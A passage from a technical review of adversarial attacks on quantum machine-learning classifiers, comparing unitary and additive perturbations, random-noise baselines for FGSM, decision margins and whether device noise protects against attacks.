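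The size of these perturbations is harder to judge. The displayed images use ε = 0.30, but the description does not specify whether this applies to pixels or normalised amplitudes. For the earlier example image with 64 white pixels, a change of 0.30 per pixel would be 0.6 times as long as the image vector and give a fidelity of about 0.74 if uncorrelated with the image. The same change per amplitude would be 4.8 times as long as the state vector and give a fidelity of 0.04. The software also clips negative values to zero, which removes part of the change.

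### A quantum circuit that generates a unitary

The unitary version, QuGAP-U, replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit placed before the classifier. Its angles are the same for every input, and training lowers the loss

L_fool + α(1 − F)²

Here F is the fidelity between the original and perturbed states, and α sets the weight of the penalty for lost fidelity. Because the penalty is squared, it is small when little fidelity is lost. It is 0.01α at a fidelity of 0.9 and 0.09α at 0.7. The penalty discourages low fidelity but doesn't rule it out, so Anil and colleagues vary α and record the resulting fidelity and misclassification rate.

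QuGAP-U penalises only the change in the data, so it can use an operation far from the identity if that operation barely changes the actual inputs. For example, the X gate barely changes the state R_Y(1.4)|0⟩.

Anil and colleagues compared the two methods on two 10-layer classifiers. The first classifier sorted spin-chain ground states into two phases with about 92% accuracy, and the second distinguished 8×8 images of 0 and 1 with about 99% accuracy. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent for each minimum average fidelity.

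| Task and method | F ≥ 0.95 | F ≥ 0.90 | F ≥ 0.85 | F ≥ 0.80 | F ≥ 0.75 | F ≥ 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin chain, qBIM | 3.18 | 6.37 | 9.44 | 13.39 | 16.68 | 23.27 |
| Spin chain, QuGAP-U | 10.54 | 54.88 | 54.88 | 54.88 | 54.88 | 54.88 |
| MNIST, qBIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, QuGAP-U | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.56 | 36.65 | 50.78 | 54.97 |

QuGAP-U is clearly stronger, but it also has far more adjustable parameters. Its generator had 30 layers for the spin chain and 200 for MNIST, while qBIM had one. For an 8×8 image, which takes six qubits, QuGAP-U had 3,600 adjustable angles and qBIM had 18. To use QuGAP-U on these images, an attacker would have to insert a 200-layer circuit in front of a 10-layer classifier.

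Giving qBIM 4, 6, 10 or 20 layers didn't improve its results on the spin chain at the same fidelity. Anil and colleagues explain that each angle must be smaller when there are more layers. But deeper QuGAP-U generators worked better on MNIST. These tests suggest that depth helps only when the constraint allows larger angles. Testing QuGAP-U with a single layer would show how much the fidelity penalty contributes on its own.

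The constant 54.88% on the spin chain looks like a one-class ceiling, although it is slightly above 50%. The test set had 500 states from each phase. If the classifier correctly classified all 500 states of one phase and 411 of the other, its accuracy would be 91.1%, close to the reported 92%. Pushing every state into the second phase would fool it on 500 of the 911 states it had classified correctly, or 54.88%. This calculation isn't in the paper, and other combinations could give the same figure.

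Anil and colleagues also optimised the whole unitary matrix on an ordinary computer, without restricting it to a circuit, and replaced it with the nearest unitary after each step. On MNIST, misclassification approached 100% as α decreased, so the perturbation must have swapped the two digits. The fidelity was much lower at that point. On the spin chain, misclassification stayed near 54%.

They attribute the difference to a limit from Gong and Deng that depends on the data distribution, but Gong and Deng's theorem assumes uniformly random states. The classifier's design may also matter. The classifier measures an extra qubit that starts in |0⟩ and that the attacker can't change, so there may be no perturbation of the data qubits that reverses every label.

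### Four-class unitary attacks, noise and hardware

Anil and colleagues report four-class results only for additive perturbations, and their unitary attacks cover two classes. Gong and Deng also tested only two-class tasks, though they call the extension to more classes straightforward. Qiu leaves that extension to future work.

The additive results don't show that unitary attacks would reach 75% with four classes. A large added vector draws all the inputs towards the same state, but a unitary preserves the fidelity between every pair of inputs. It can therefore move the whole dataset into one class only if the inputs fit in that class's region of the state space without getting closer together. If the classes divide the space equally, that region is half as large with four classes as with two.

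*Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* partly fills this gap with simulated unitary attacks on two-class and four-class tasks. The four-class classifiers had 20 or 40 layers and, before the attack, were 79.8% to 92.2% accurate on 16×16 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The adversarial layers start as the identity, and training adjusts their angles while the classifier stays fixed. The same trained layers act on every input, so layers placed before the classifier form a universal unitary perturbation.

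The experiments also tested adversarial layers placed a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the classifier. An attacker could insert layers there if several processors shared the computation and one of them altered the state it passed on. In some cases, these layers did more damage than layers placed before the classifier.

The results aren't directly comparable with those of QuGAP-U. The adversarial layers before the classifier can act on the extra qubits that carry the label, which gives the attacker more control than access to the data alone would. The experiments also measure attack strength by the distance of the added gates from the identity instead of by fidelity.

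All of these universal attacks ran in noiseless simulations. Gong and Deng called for an experimental demonstration, and Anil and colleagues left noise and real hardware to future work. A hardware experiment, *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), used PGD to attack individual training samples.

The same experiment used crosstalk, an unwanted interaction between qubits, to imitate adversarial inputs on a trapped-ion processor. A single crosstalk setting that fooled the classifier on many inputs would be a universal perturbation, but the reported effect is small. On average, the outputs with crosstalk were almost equally far from those for adversarial inputs (0.1236) and those for clean inputs (0.1270).

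## Comparing the attack with random noise

Any disturbance of the same size might reduce accuracy as much as an FGSM attack does, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the gradient caused it. Even the smallest FGSM step that Lu and colleagues tried on spin-chain states was 1.6 times as long as the state vector. Adding a random vector of that length leaves a fidelity of only about 0.28 with the original state, so random noise alone would probably have caused many errors.

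A random baseline can show whether the errors depend on the gradient. The tester disturbs the same inputs by the same amount, but in random directions, and counts the errors again. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing neural network defences, recommends trying at least 10,000 random draws per input and checking that they succeed less often than white-box attacks.

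### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. It can differ from the fall in accuracy, because a perturbation can also correct mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and random noise causes errors on 10 of these but corrects 6 of the other 20. Accuracy falls by 4 points, while the success rate is 10/80, or 12.5%.

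FGSM uses the true label to raise the loss, so it rarely corrects an input that the circuit had misclassified. Random noise does so more often, which offsets some of the errors it causes. Comparing how far each one lowers accuracy can therefore make the gradient look more useful than it is.

### How much the gradient should help

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an input with d components. To first order, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁.

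Now suppose the tester chooses each sign by tossing a coin. The change in the loss is ε times a sum of terms +gᵢ or −gᵢ. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is ε√(g₁² + … + g_d²), or ε‖g‖₂. The expected advantage of FGSM is therefore

‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ ≤ √d

The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is 1 when only one derivative is non-zero, and reaches its maximum, the square root of the number of components, when all the derivatives have the same size. For the gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), ‖g‖₁ is 0.6 and ‖g‖₂ is 0.37, so the ratio is 1.6, close to the maximum of √3, or 1.7. The maximum is 2 for four components and 16 for 256.

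Many studies compare FGSM with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. This noise has a typical length of ε√(d/3), compared with ε√d for the FGSM perturbation. The shorter noise makes FGSM's apparent advantage larger by a factor of √3 that is unrelated to the gradient.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for the distance to a label change. For a linear classifier, random noise must be longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also find that when an attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest adversarial perturbation is longer by a factor of about √(d/m). An attacker limited to a subspace with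 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation about ten times as long as one who could use all of them.

The curvature condition may fail for angle encoding. If an attack needs to change each of 256 angles by 0.1 radians, random noise 16 times as large would change each angle by 1.6 radians, about a quarter turn. The circuit's output is no longer close to linear over that distance.

### Why success rates can differ by more

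An attack succeeds only if it moves the output past a threshold, so one that shifts the output modestly more than random noise does can succeed far more often. The table shows this for a linear classifier in which every feature matters equally. The first column gives the shift needed to change the label as a share of the shift that FGSM produces, and FGSM succeeds in every row.

| Shift needed | Random signs, 4 features | Uniform noise, 4 features | Random signs, 256 features |
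|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 25% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 6% | 1.7% | effectively 0 |
| 90% | 6% | 0.007% | effectively 0 |

With four features, random signs have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all of FGSM's signs, so their success rate never falls below 6%. Uniform noise would have to be close to its limit in all four components to change the label in the last row.

The ratio of success rates also depends on the budget ε. On a linear classifier, random noise moves the output away from the threshold half the time, so it succeeds in at most half of all draws. At large budgets it approaches that limit, and the advantage of FGSM shrinks to a factor of two. The ratio at a single ε is therefore a poor measure of how useful the gradient is in general.

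The comparison depends heavily on the type of noise. In the earlier one-qubit classifier, the label changes once x rises by more than 0.27. At ε = 0.3, FGSM always succeeds. Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 succeeds about 5% of the time, because only values above 0.27 change the label. A random step of exactly +0.3 or −0.3 succeeds half the time.

Widening the uniform noise to ±0.52 gives it the same root-mean-square length as the FGSM step and raises its success rate to 24%, but some draws then exceed the attacker's budget. Random signs avoid this problem because they match FGSM in both range and length.

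### Comparing at equal fidelity

Lu and colleagues compared their attacks with depolarising noise, which in their version leaves a qubit unchanged with probability 1 − β and otherwise applies an X, Y or Z gate at random. They applied it once to every qubit of the encoded state and averaged the results over 1,000 random realisations. Unlike noise inside the classifier, this noise disturbs only the input and not the computation.

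Lu and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 20-layer digit classifiers fell roughly linearly as random noise lowered the average fidelity. Under attack, accuracy dropped steeply as soon as fidelity fell below 1. They conclude that adversarial perturbations are not random noise and that quantum classifiers are fairly robust to random noise.

Their second conclusion doesn't follow from the straight line. With β = 0.01 and eight qubits, the noise leaves the state unchanged 92% of the time. In the other 8% it applies a whole gate to at least one qubit, which can change the state drastically. For example, an X gate on one qubit of an amplitude-encoded image swaps one half of the pixels with the other. If the software classified each realisation separately, accuracy and average fidelity would both fall in proportion to how often such errors occur. The line would then be nearly straight for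 weak noise even if every error caused a misclassification.

Equal fidelity is also a questionable way to match the two disturbances, because the attack produces a pure state while depolarising noise, on average, produces a mixed one. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of fidelity that covers both kinds of state. For two classes, it proves a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness in terms of fidelity, so fidelity is a sound basis for a guarantee. But a guarantee has to hold for even the most harmful state at a given fidelity, and other states at that fidelity may do much less damage.

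For a single qubit in a pure state, depolarising noise with β = 0.15 gives a fidelity of 0.90 and a trace distance of 0.10. It multiplies ⟨Z⟩ by 0.8, so it cannot change the sign of ⟨Z⟩. A perturbation that keeps the state pure and gives the same fidelity has a trace distance of 0.32 and can change ⟨Z⟩ by up to 0.63. Some of the gap between Lu and colleagues' curves may therefore come from comparing a mixed state with a pure one.

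A fairer baseline would add a random vector to the amplitudes and renormalise, with its length chosen to give the same fidelity as the attack. For a classifier that reads one of eight data qubits and starts with ⟨Z⟩ = 0.56, the most harmful change of state at a fidelity of 0.90 would lower ⟨Z⟩ to −0.05 and change the label. A random vector would typically leave it at about 0.50 ± 0.03. This estimate isn't in Lu and colleagues' paper, but it supports their first conclusion.

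Random noise is also a poor substitute for attacks in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on images with random-sign or uniform noise added, and FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images, respectively. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate under attack to 17.9%. Lu and colleagues found that adding attacked examples to the training data helped a quantum classifier noticeably more than adding noisy ones.

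### Two traffic classifiers with different margins

Ajmal and colleagues compared FGSM with uniform noise of the same maximum size, applied to the same four rotation angles. Their data come from CICIDS2017, a public collection of recorded network traffic. They used 2,000 records for training and model selection and 500 for testing.

Two classifiers were trained with the same 4-qubit circuit. The first was trained on the full training set with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, and the best of five random starts was chosen on separate validation data. The second was trained on random batches of 32 records with COBYLA, a gradient-free optimiser. Test accuracy was 92.2% for the first and 86.8% for the second.

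The decision margins differed far more. Ajmal and colleagues define a model's margin as the median distance of ⟨Z⟩ from zero over the attack traffic that the model classifies correctly. The margin was 0.54 for the first model and 0.07 for the second.

They then tried to disguise attack traffic as benign. The table gives success rates over the records that each model initially classified correctly. The results for noise are averages over ten draws.

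| Margin | ε | FGSM | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 53.3% | 11.6% |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 60.0% | 17.3% |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 91.1% | 26.7% |
| 0.54 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.54 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 71.7% | 3.5% |

At ε = 0.05, FGSM succeeds about 24 times as often as noise on the narrow-margin model. At ε = 0.50, the factor is only 3.4, because large random perturbations often cross the boundary too.

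The factor of 24 depends partly on the baseline. Only 45 of the 60 attack records count for this model, because it misclassified the other 15 before any attack. FGSM fooled it on 22 of the 45 (49%), while noise succeeded about nine times in 450 trials (2%). Random signs would match FGSM's signs in one draw out of 16 on average, so they would succeed at least 3.1% of the time on average. The factor could not exceed 16 against that baseline.

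The small number of sign patterns also weakens Ajmal and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the model secret is a meaningful part of a defence, especially against small perturbations. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the labels could try all 16 patterns, one of which is the FGSM step. Keeping the gradient secret would help much more with 256 features, where trying every pattern is impossible.

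### How far the margin explains the difference

The encoding sets a minimum budget for any given margin. If every angle changes by ε, the fidelity between the original and perturbed states is cos⁸(ε/2). For small changes, an input with output ⟨Z⟩ can change its label only if

ε ≥ ½ arcsin|⟨Z⟩|

This calculation, which isn't in Ajmal and colleagues' paper, gives a minimum change per angle of about 0.035 to flip an input with a margin of 0.07, and about 0.29 for a margin of 0.54. No perturbation that changes each angle by less than 0.29 can flip the median input of the wide-margin model, whether or not it uses the gradient. The measured success rates fit this limit, rising from 5.0% at ε = 0.20 to 71.7% at ε = 0.50.

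A wide margin therefore guarantees some protection, however the model was trained. An attack can still fail against a narrow margin, because success just above the minimum also depends on how steeply the output varies with each angle. That steepness could differ between training methods.

Ajmal and colleagues acknowledge that their two models differ in optimiser as well as margin, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They tried to separate them by training with a single optimiser for different lengths of time. Across 18 runs, the margin ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, well above 0.07. Within that range, the relationship between margin and attack success was inconsistent, and the runs that reached high accuracy were the ones that became easier to attack. They therefore describe margin as associated with vulnerability and don't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

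### Two comparisons that don't isolate the gradient

Akter and colleagues report that their QFGSM attack lowered a quantum malware classifier's accuracy more than random noise did. On the full dataset, accuracy fell from 55% to 50% with noise and to 44% with QFGSM. But QFGSM changes the classifier's parameters, while they added the Gaussian noise to the training data, so equal values of ε wouldn't make the two disturbances equally large. A matched baseline would have added random signs to the same parameters.

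The results also vary too much to support a precise comparison. Across the 20 portions of the dataset, noise lowered average accuracy by only about 3 points, and accuracy rose in seven of them, once from 38% to 72%. Such swings suggest that much of the change Akter and colleagues measured came from differences between training runs or from small test sets.

Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, tested a two-qubit classifier on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. It classified 88 of 100 test points correctly. FGSM lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and by an average of 6.9 over seven values of ε, including zero. Their "quantum-state attack" raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

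They interpret this as showing that quantum classifiers are much more vulnerable to changes in classical inputs than to changes in quantum states. However, their quantum-state attack adds uniform random noise to the encoding angles and doesn't use the gradient. In their circuit, each feature sets a rotation angle, so disturbing the angles is much the same as disturbing the features. The experiment therefore can't show which stage is more vulnerable, because it compares a guided perturbation with an unguided one. Ajmal and colleagues make this distinction explicitly when they describe their own baseline.

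The result is unsurprising for a random baseline. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points, or about three more correct labels across the seven tests of 100 examples each.

### Reporting the comparison

A useful report gives the accuracy before the attack, the number of inputs initially classified correctly, and the success rate over those inputs. The number matters because a classifier that starts with many errors leaves fewer inputs to attack. The attack and the random noise should both be tested on the same inputs over a range of perturbation budgets, with random signs as one of the noise baselines.

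The random test needs many draws, and researchers should state how they combine the results. In the one-qubit example, uniform noise succeeds in about 5% of draws, but the chance that at least one of 100 draws succeeds is 99%. The average over draws is the relevant measure for an accidental disturbance, while the chance of at least one success applies to an attacker who can keep trying until the label changes.

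Each rate also needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of inputs. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Ajmal and colleagues use it in several of their tables but not in their comparison with noise, where it would give a 95% range of 35% to 63% for the 22 successes in 45. Even no successes in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Repeating the random draws doesn't narrow this uncertainty, because every draw uses the same inputs.

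The tester can calculate the margin from outputs already computed. The median margin alone does not describe the inputs closest to the boundary. In the wide-margin model, the median was 0.54, but the three records that FGSM flipped at ε = 0.20 must have had outputs within about 0.39 of the threshold. Reporting a low percentile of the margin as well would show how many such inputs there are.

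## How device noise changes attack success

Gate errors distort the state that a quantum circuit computes. This might weaken the attacker's perturbation, or it might push the output closer to the decision threshold and make the attack easier. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, by Du, Hsieh and colleagues, supports the first possibility. Ajmal and colleagues support the second and advise against relying on device noise as a defence. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee, while Ajmal and colleagues count how often FGSM succeeds against classifiers trained under noise.

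### A guarantee that grows with the noise

Du and colleagues study depolarising noise that acts on all the qubits together. With probability p, it replaces the whole state by a completely random one. No later gate can make a random state less random, so the effect is the same wherever in the circuit the noise occurs. If each of K classes corresponds to the same number of measurement outcomes, the noise changes the probability of class k from yₖ to

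ỹₖ = p/K + (1 − p)yₖ

Their argument borrows from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records in a database. An algorithm meets the standard if a small change in its input can change the probability of any output only by a limited factor. An attacker also makes a small change to the input, so the same limit constrains the attack. Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2024), in *Constructing Optimal Noise Channels for Enhanced Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, give a general form of the proof. For depolarising noise it has four steps:

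1. The noise gives every class a probability of at least p/K.
2. If the attacker moves the state by a trace distance of at most τ, no noisy class probability changes by more than (1 − p)τ.
3. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most r = 1 + K(1 − p)τ/p.
4. At worst, the attacker divides the leading class's probability by r and multiplies the runner-up's by r. The label is safe if the leading class was more than r² times as probable as the runner-up.

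Let B be the ratio of those two noisy probabilities before the attack. The label can't change if

τ < (√B − 1)p / (K(1 − p))

The guaranteed τ grows with the noise, as Du and colleagues say. For a two-class classifier with a noiseless ⟨Z⟩ of 0.56, it is 0.004 at p = 0.01, 0.04 at p = 0.1, 0.17 at p = 0.5 and 0.26 at p = 0.9.

However, the same classifier has a better guarantee without noise. A change of state can move ⟨Z⟩ by at most 2τ, so the label cannot change for any τ below 0.28. The privacy bound can never exceed this direct guarantee, for any p or K. Because √B − 1 is at most (B − 1)/2, the privacy formula gives at most half the gap between the two highest noiseless class probabilities, and the direct argument gives exactly half.

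This comparison, which isn't in Du and colleagues' paper, changes what their result means. Noise lets one method of proof give a tighter guarantee, but it doesn't make the classifier safer. Without noise, a class probability can be so close to zero that a tiny change multiplies it by a huge factor, so a proof that relies on limiting that factor guarantees nothing.

Du and colleagues also note that their two-class bound, unlike Liu and Wittek's result, doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. However, the dimension still affects the guaranteed τ through the output ⟨Z⟩. A typical random 20-qubit state has |⟨Z⟩| near 0.001, so its guaranteed τ can't exceed about 0.0005.

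### The test on one flower

To test the bound, Du and colleagues trained a two-qubit classifier to distinguish two species of iris. It labelled all 40 test flowers correctly. They then added noise to the trained circuit and attacked one flower with an iterated form of FGSM. They write the attacker's loss in terms of the noiseless outputs, so the attacker ignored the noise.

| Noise p | Budget τ | B | r² | Correct class before | Correct class after |
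|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.85 | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.96 | 54.5% | 49.4% |

Only the first row meets the condition B > r². The label also survived in the second row, which is consistent with the theorem because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the third row, the attack succeeded. (The paper prints the three values of r, which are 1.04, 1.36 and 1.40, as though they were the logarithms of r.)

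The test has no control that runs the same attack on a noiseless circuit. Without noise, the flower's correct class has a probability of 58.9%, so the direct guarantee covers any τ below 0.089. An attack with a budget of 0.02 would therefore have failed even on a noiseless circuit.

The attack also seems to have exceeded its budget. In the first row the probability fell by 1.5 percentage points, but a trace distance of 0.02 allows a fall of only 1 point at p = 0.5. This is probably because the sign steps can change each of four amplitudes by the full budget, which gives a vector twice as long as intended.

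### Why uniform noise leaves FGSM unchanged

With exact outputs, this kind of noise does not change the success rate of an FGSM attack on an already trained classifier, for any p below 1. The noise multiplies every class probability by 1 − p and then adds the same amount to each, so the most probable class stays the same, as Du and colleagues prove. It also multiplies every derivative of these probabilities by 1 − p, which leaves the sign unchanged. If the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, the attacker therefore produces the same input, and the classifier gives it the same label.

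In the earlier one-qubit example, a step of 0.3 moved the output from 0.27 to −0.03. With p = 0.5, the same step moves it from 0.13 to −0.015. The noise halves both the margin and the attack's effect on the output.

This equality can fail, for example, when the loss compares several outputs through a softmax. Shrinking the outputs then changes how much weight each class gets in the gradient, which can reverse the signs of some of its components.

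Uneven noise, such as amplitude damping, can also change whether an attack succeeds. Amplitude damping relaxes a qubit from |1⟩ to |0⟩ with probability γ, which changes ⟨Z⟩ to (1 − γ)⟨Z⟩ + γ. With γ = 0.1 just before the measurement, the attacked output in the one-qubit example becomes +0.07 instead of −0.03, and the attack fails. But the same noise makes inputs of the other class easier to attack, because it moves their outputs towards the threshold.

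Errors on individual gates also affect the output unevenly, because the output of a large circuit is a sum of terms that pass through different numbers of noisy gates. Suppose two terms, +0.40 and −0.35, give an output of +0.05. If noise shrinks the first by 20% and the second by 5%, the output becomes about −0.01 and the label changes without any attack.

A finite number of shots can also make noise look protective. In a second test by Du and colleagues, with 300 shots, the noiseless classifier's accuracy fell to zero at an attack length of 0.4, while classifiers with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8 still got some labels right. For example, an attack might lower the probability of the correct class from 0.60 to 0.40. Without noise, 300 shots almost always give the right label before the attack and the wrong one after it. With p = 0.8, the probabilities become 0.52 and 0.48, so the label is right about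 76% of the time before the attack and 24% after it. The noise raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to 24%, but only by making the labels partly random, and it lowers accuracy without an attack by as much.

### Classifiers retrained under noise

Ajmal and colleagues placed a single-qubit depolarising channel, the kind Lu and colleagues used, after every gate of their traffic classifier. At each noise level, they trained new classifiers on the same 400 records from three random starts and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.30. Accuracies are averages over the three starts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

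| Error rate per gate | Accuracy | Margin | FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0.54 | 33.3% [23, 46] |
| 0.001 | 89.1% | 0.46 | 36.7% [26, 49] |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 0.32 | 36.7% [26, 49] |
| 0.05 | 88.2% | 0.06 | 53.3% [41, 65] |

For comparison, the IBM processor in the study has a median error rate of about 0.0001 for one-qubit gates and 0.001 for two-qubit gates. At realistic rates, noise made little difference to any of the three measures. Attack success rose clearly only at a rate of 0.05, about fifty times the processor's two-qubit rate.

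Even that rise in attack success is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 20 successes in 60 attacks without noise and 32 in 60 at the highest noise level. The two intervals overlap, though that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of attacks were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But that calculation doesn't account for differences between training runs, and accuracy varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 7 to 11 percentage points.

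The margin is a poor predictor of attack success under device noise. As the error rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the margin fell from 0.46 to 0.32, but attack success stayed at 36.7%. At the highest noise level, the margin was 0.06, close to the 0.07 of the narrow-margin classifier in the noiseless comparison. FGSM fooled that noiseless classifier on 60% of inputs at ε = 0.20, but fooled the noisy one on only 53% at the larger budget of ε = 0.30. This is consistent with noise shrinking both the margin and the effect of the attack.

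Ajmal and colleagues recognise that noise shrinks the margin mechanically and that this alone can't change a label. They attribute the higher success rate to inputs actually lying closer to the boundary. Retraining would explain the increase equally well, because each row of the table describes different trained circuits.

Retraining may explain part of the fall in the margin. The circuit has 28 one-qubit gates and 12 two-qubit gates, so it has at most 52 single-qubit noise channels, counting two for each two-qubit gate. At an error rate of 0.001, each channel shrinks the terms it affects by about 0.13%. If all 52 affected every term, the margin would fall by about 7%, but it fell by 15%. Uneven shrinking of the terms could account for some of the difference, and so could different parameters after retraining.

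The experiment therefore doesn't support Ajmal and colleagues' further inference that an attacker could make the classifier easier to fool by making the device noisier, for example through crosstalk. Such an attacker would change the noise but not the trained parameters. Testing the claim would require raising the error rate of one trained circuit while keeping its parameters fixed. It would also help to attack that circuit twice, once with gradients computed through the noise and once with noiseless gradients, since the paper doesn't specify which produced these results.

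### Noise added after training

In *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) trained classifiers without noise, then added depolarising noise and computed the attack gradients through the noisy circuit. The attacker therefore knew the noise. The simulator gave exact outputs.

On three small two-class datasets, noise raised accuracy under attack mainly at large attack budgets, typically once accuracy was already near or below 50%. A rise towards 50% from below may only mean that the predicted labels have become more random. Noise brought no significant gain in classifying the digits 1 and 9, even when combined with training on attacked images, or in classifying four or ten digits.

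They also give figures for a classifier that distinguishes aeroplanes from lorries, using 200 test images and a step of 0.03 on processed image features:

| Noise p | Accuracy before | Loss from the attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 26.5 points | 56.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 21 points | 58.0% |
| 0.5 or 0.9 | 49.0% | none | 49.0% |

At p = 0.1, the attack lowers accuracy by 5.5 percentage points less than it does without noise. Most of that difference comes from the lower starting accuracy, and the remaining 2 points amount to four images. At p = 0.5, the attack does not lower accuracy because the classifier is already at chance.

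If the noise had been uniform and the outputs exact, the first column would have stayed at 82.5%. So either the noise was uneven, or it shrank the outputs of this 80-layer circuit until they were too close together for the software to distinguish.

Winderl and colleagues conclude that more noise shortens the guaranteed distance in practice, which seems to contradict Du and colleagues' formula. For the digits 1 and 9, the average guaranteed trace distance fell from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5. Working backwards from these figures gives a gap between the two class probabilities of about 0.35 at p = 0.1 and 0.003 at p = 0.5. A single uniform channel would have reduced the gap by a factor of only 1.8. The circuit probably contained much more noise than p accounts for, in which case the figures don't refute the formula.

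They also apply the guarantee to attacks limited in the max norm, reasoning that a vector's max norm is never larger than its Euclidean length. This is a mistake, because the guarantee requires a small Euclidean length, and a small max norm doesn't ensure that. A sign step that changes each of 256 amplitudes by the same amount has a Euclidean length 16 times that amount, so a guaranteed distance of 0.024 covers changes of only 0.0015 per amplitude.

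### Studies that leave the question open

The critical evaluation by Nowmi and colleagues calls noise an unreliable passive defence, but it doesn't test noise against FGSM or PGD because computing those attacks under noise on the full datasets required too much computation. Their conclusion comes from attacks on training data and from backdoors, which make a classifier give a chosen label when an input contains a hidden trigger. With the same two-layer circuit design and an error rate of 0.01 per gate, noise cut the success of one backdoor from 97% to 28% on handwritten digits but raised it from 57% to 72% on Android malware.

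In the same results, noise reduced the accuracy of a 50-layer classifier with amplitude encoding from 92.6% to 9.7% on ten digits, which is no better than guessing. In this design, an ordinary neural-network layer turns the qubits' ⟨Z⟩ values into class scores. Such a layer usually adds a fixed offset to each score, and noise doesn't shrink the offsets. If the ⟨Z⟩ values become small enough, the classifier gives every input the class with the largest offset. The shrinking argument therefore fails for such designs, even when the noise is uniform.

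When noise sharply lowers a classifier's accuracy, attacks can look harmless. Nowmi and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it. In one noisy test, training on data with half the labels changed gave a ratio of 3.33, because the classifier's accuracy was only 4.9% without the attack.

Maußner and Reers (2025) ran FGSM and PGD on noisy simulators and tested retraining on attacked inputs as a defence. Ajmal and colleagues cite the study but don't give its success rates or say what the attacker knew about the noise. In a 2026 study, also cited by Ajmal and colleagues, Maußner and Reers gave the attacker a device's noise profile. Perturbations tuned to that profile became less effective when the device's calibration or qubit connections changed. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a noiseless simulator, as Ajmal and colleagues did for their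 hardware tests.

### Noise as a deliberate defence

A defender can add noise on purpose and choose its form. In their 2024 paper, Winderl and colleagues describe a noise channel by two numbers. The first, α, limits the trace distance between two states after the noise, as a fraction of their distance before it. The second, γ, is the lowest probability that any class can have. The factor in the privacy argument then becomes

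r = 1 + ατ/γ

Depolarising noise has α = 1 − p and γ = p/K. For two classes, α = 0 and γ = 0.5 make the output equivalent to a coin toss. The guaranteed distance is then infinite because the input doesn't affect the result, so a guaranteed distance is of little use without the corresponding accuracy.

An optimisation program found the channel that gave the correct classes the highest total probability for chosen limits on α and γ. In simulations with up to three qubits, classifiers with the optimised channel withstood FGSM better than those with depolarising noise. A little depolarising noise came close to the optimum on most datasets, but the benefit faded as the noise increased. It is unclear whether the attacker's gradient accounted for the added noise.

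The optimised channel is a benchmark rather than a usable defence, because Winderl and colleagues fitted it to the test inputs and their correct labels, which a defender wouldn't have. They describe the noise as hypothetical, meant to be simulated and not built.

Random rotations before the classifier are easier to carry out. Winderl and colleagues claim to recover an existing privacy bound for them, but their derivation requires both classes in a two-class problem to have a probability of at least one half. That is possible only if the classifier is undecided, so the derivation doesn't establish the bound.

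In Gong and colleagues' randomised encodings, the defender applies a random unitary to the encoded state and relies on the attacker not knowing which one. They prove that the gradients an attacker could use to train a perturbing circuit then become exponentially small as the number of qubits grows. Winderl and colleagues left this defence out of their 2023 tests because it protects quantum states, whereas they studied edits to classical data. Nowmi and colleagues left it out because simulating the extra gates took too much computation.

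FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which even a small gradient has. A small gradient would therefore hardly hinder an attacker who learned the random unitary and could simulate the circuit, but an attacker who had to measure the gradient on a device would need a very large number of shots to find its sign.

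## What it costs to measure the gradient

The parameter-shift rule gives an exact derivative only if the two expectation values it uses are exact. A device estimates each ⟨Z⟩ from N shots, with a standard error of √((1 − ⟨Z⟩²)/N), so the derivative has some error too.

### How often the sign is wrong

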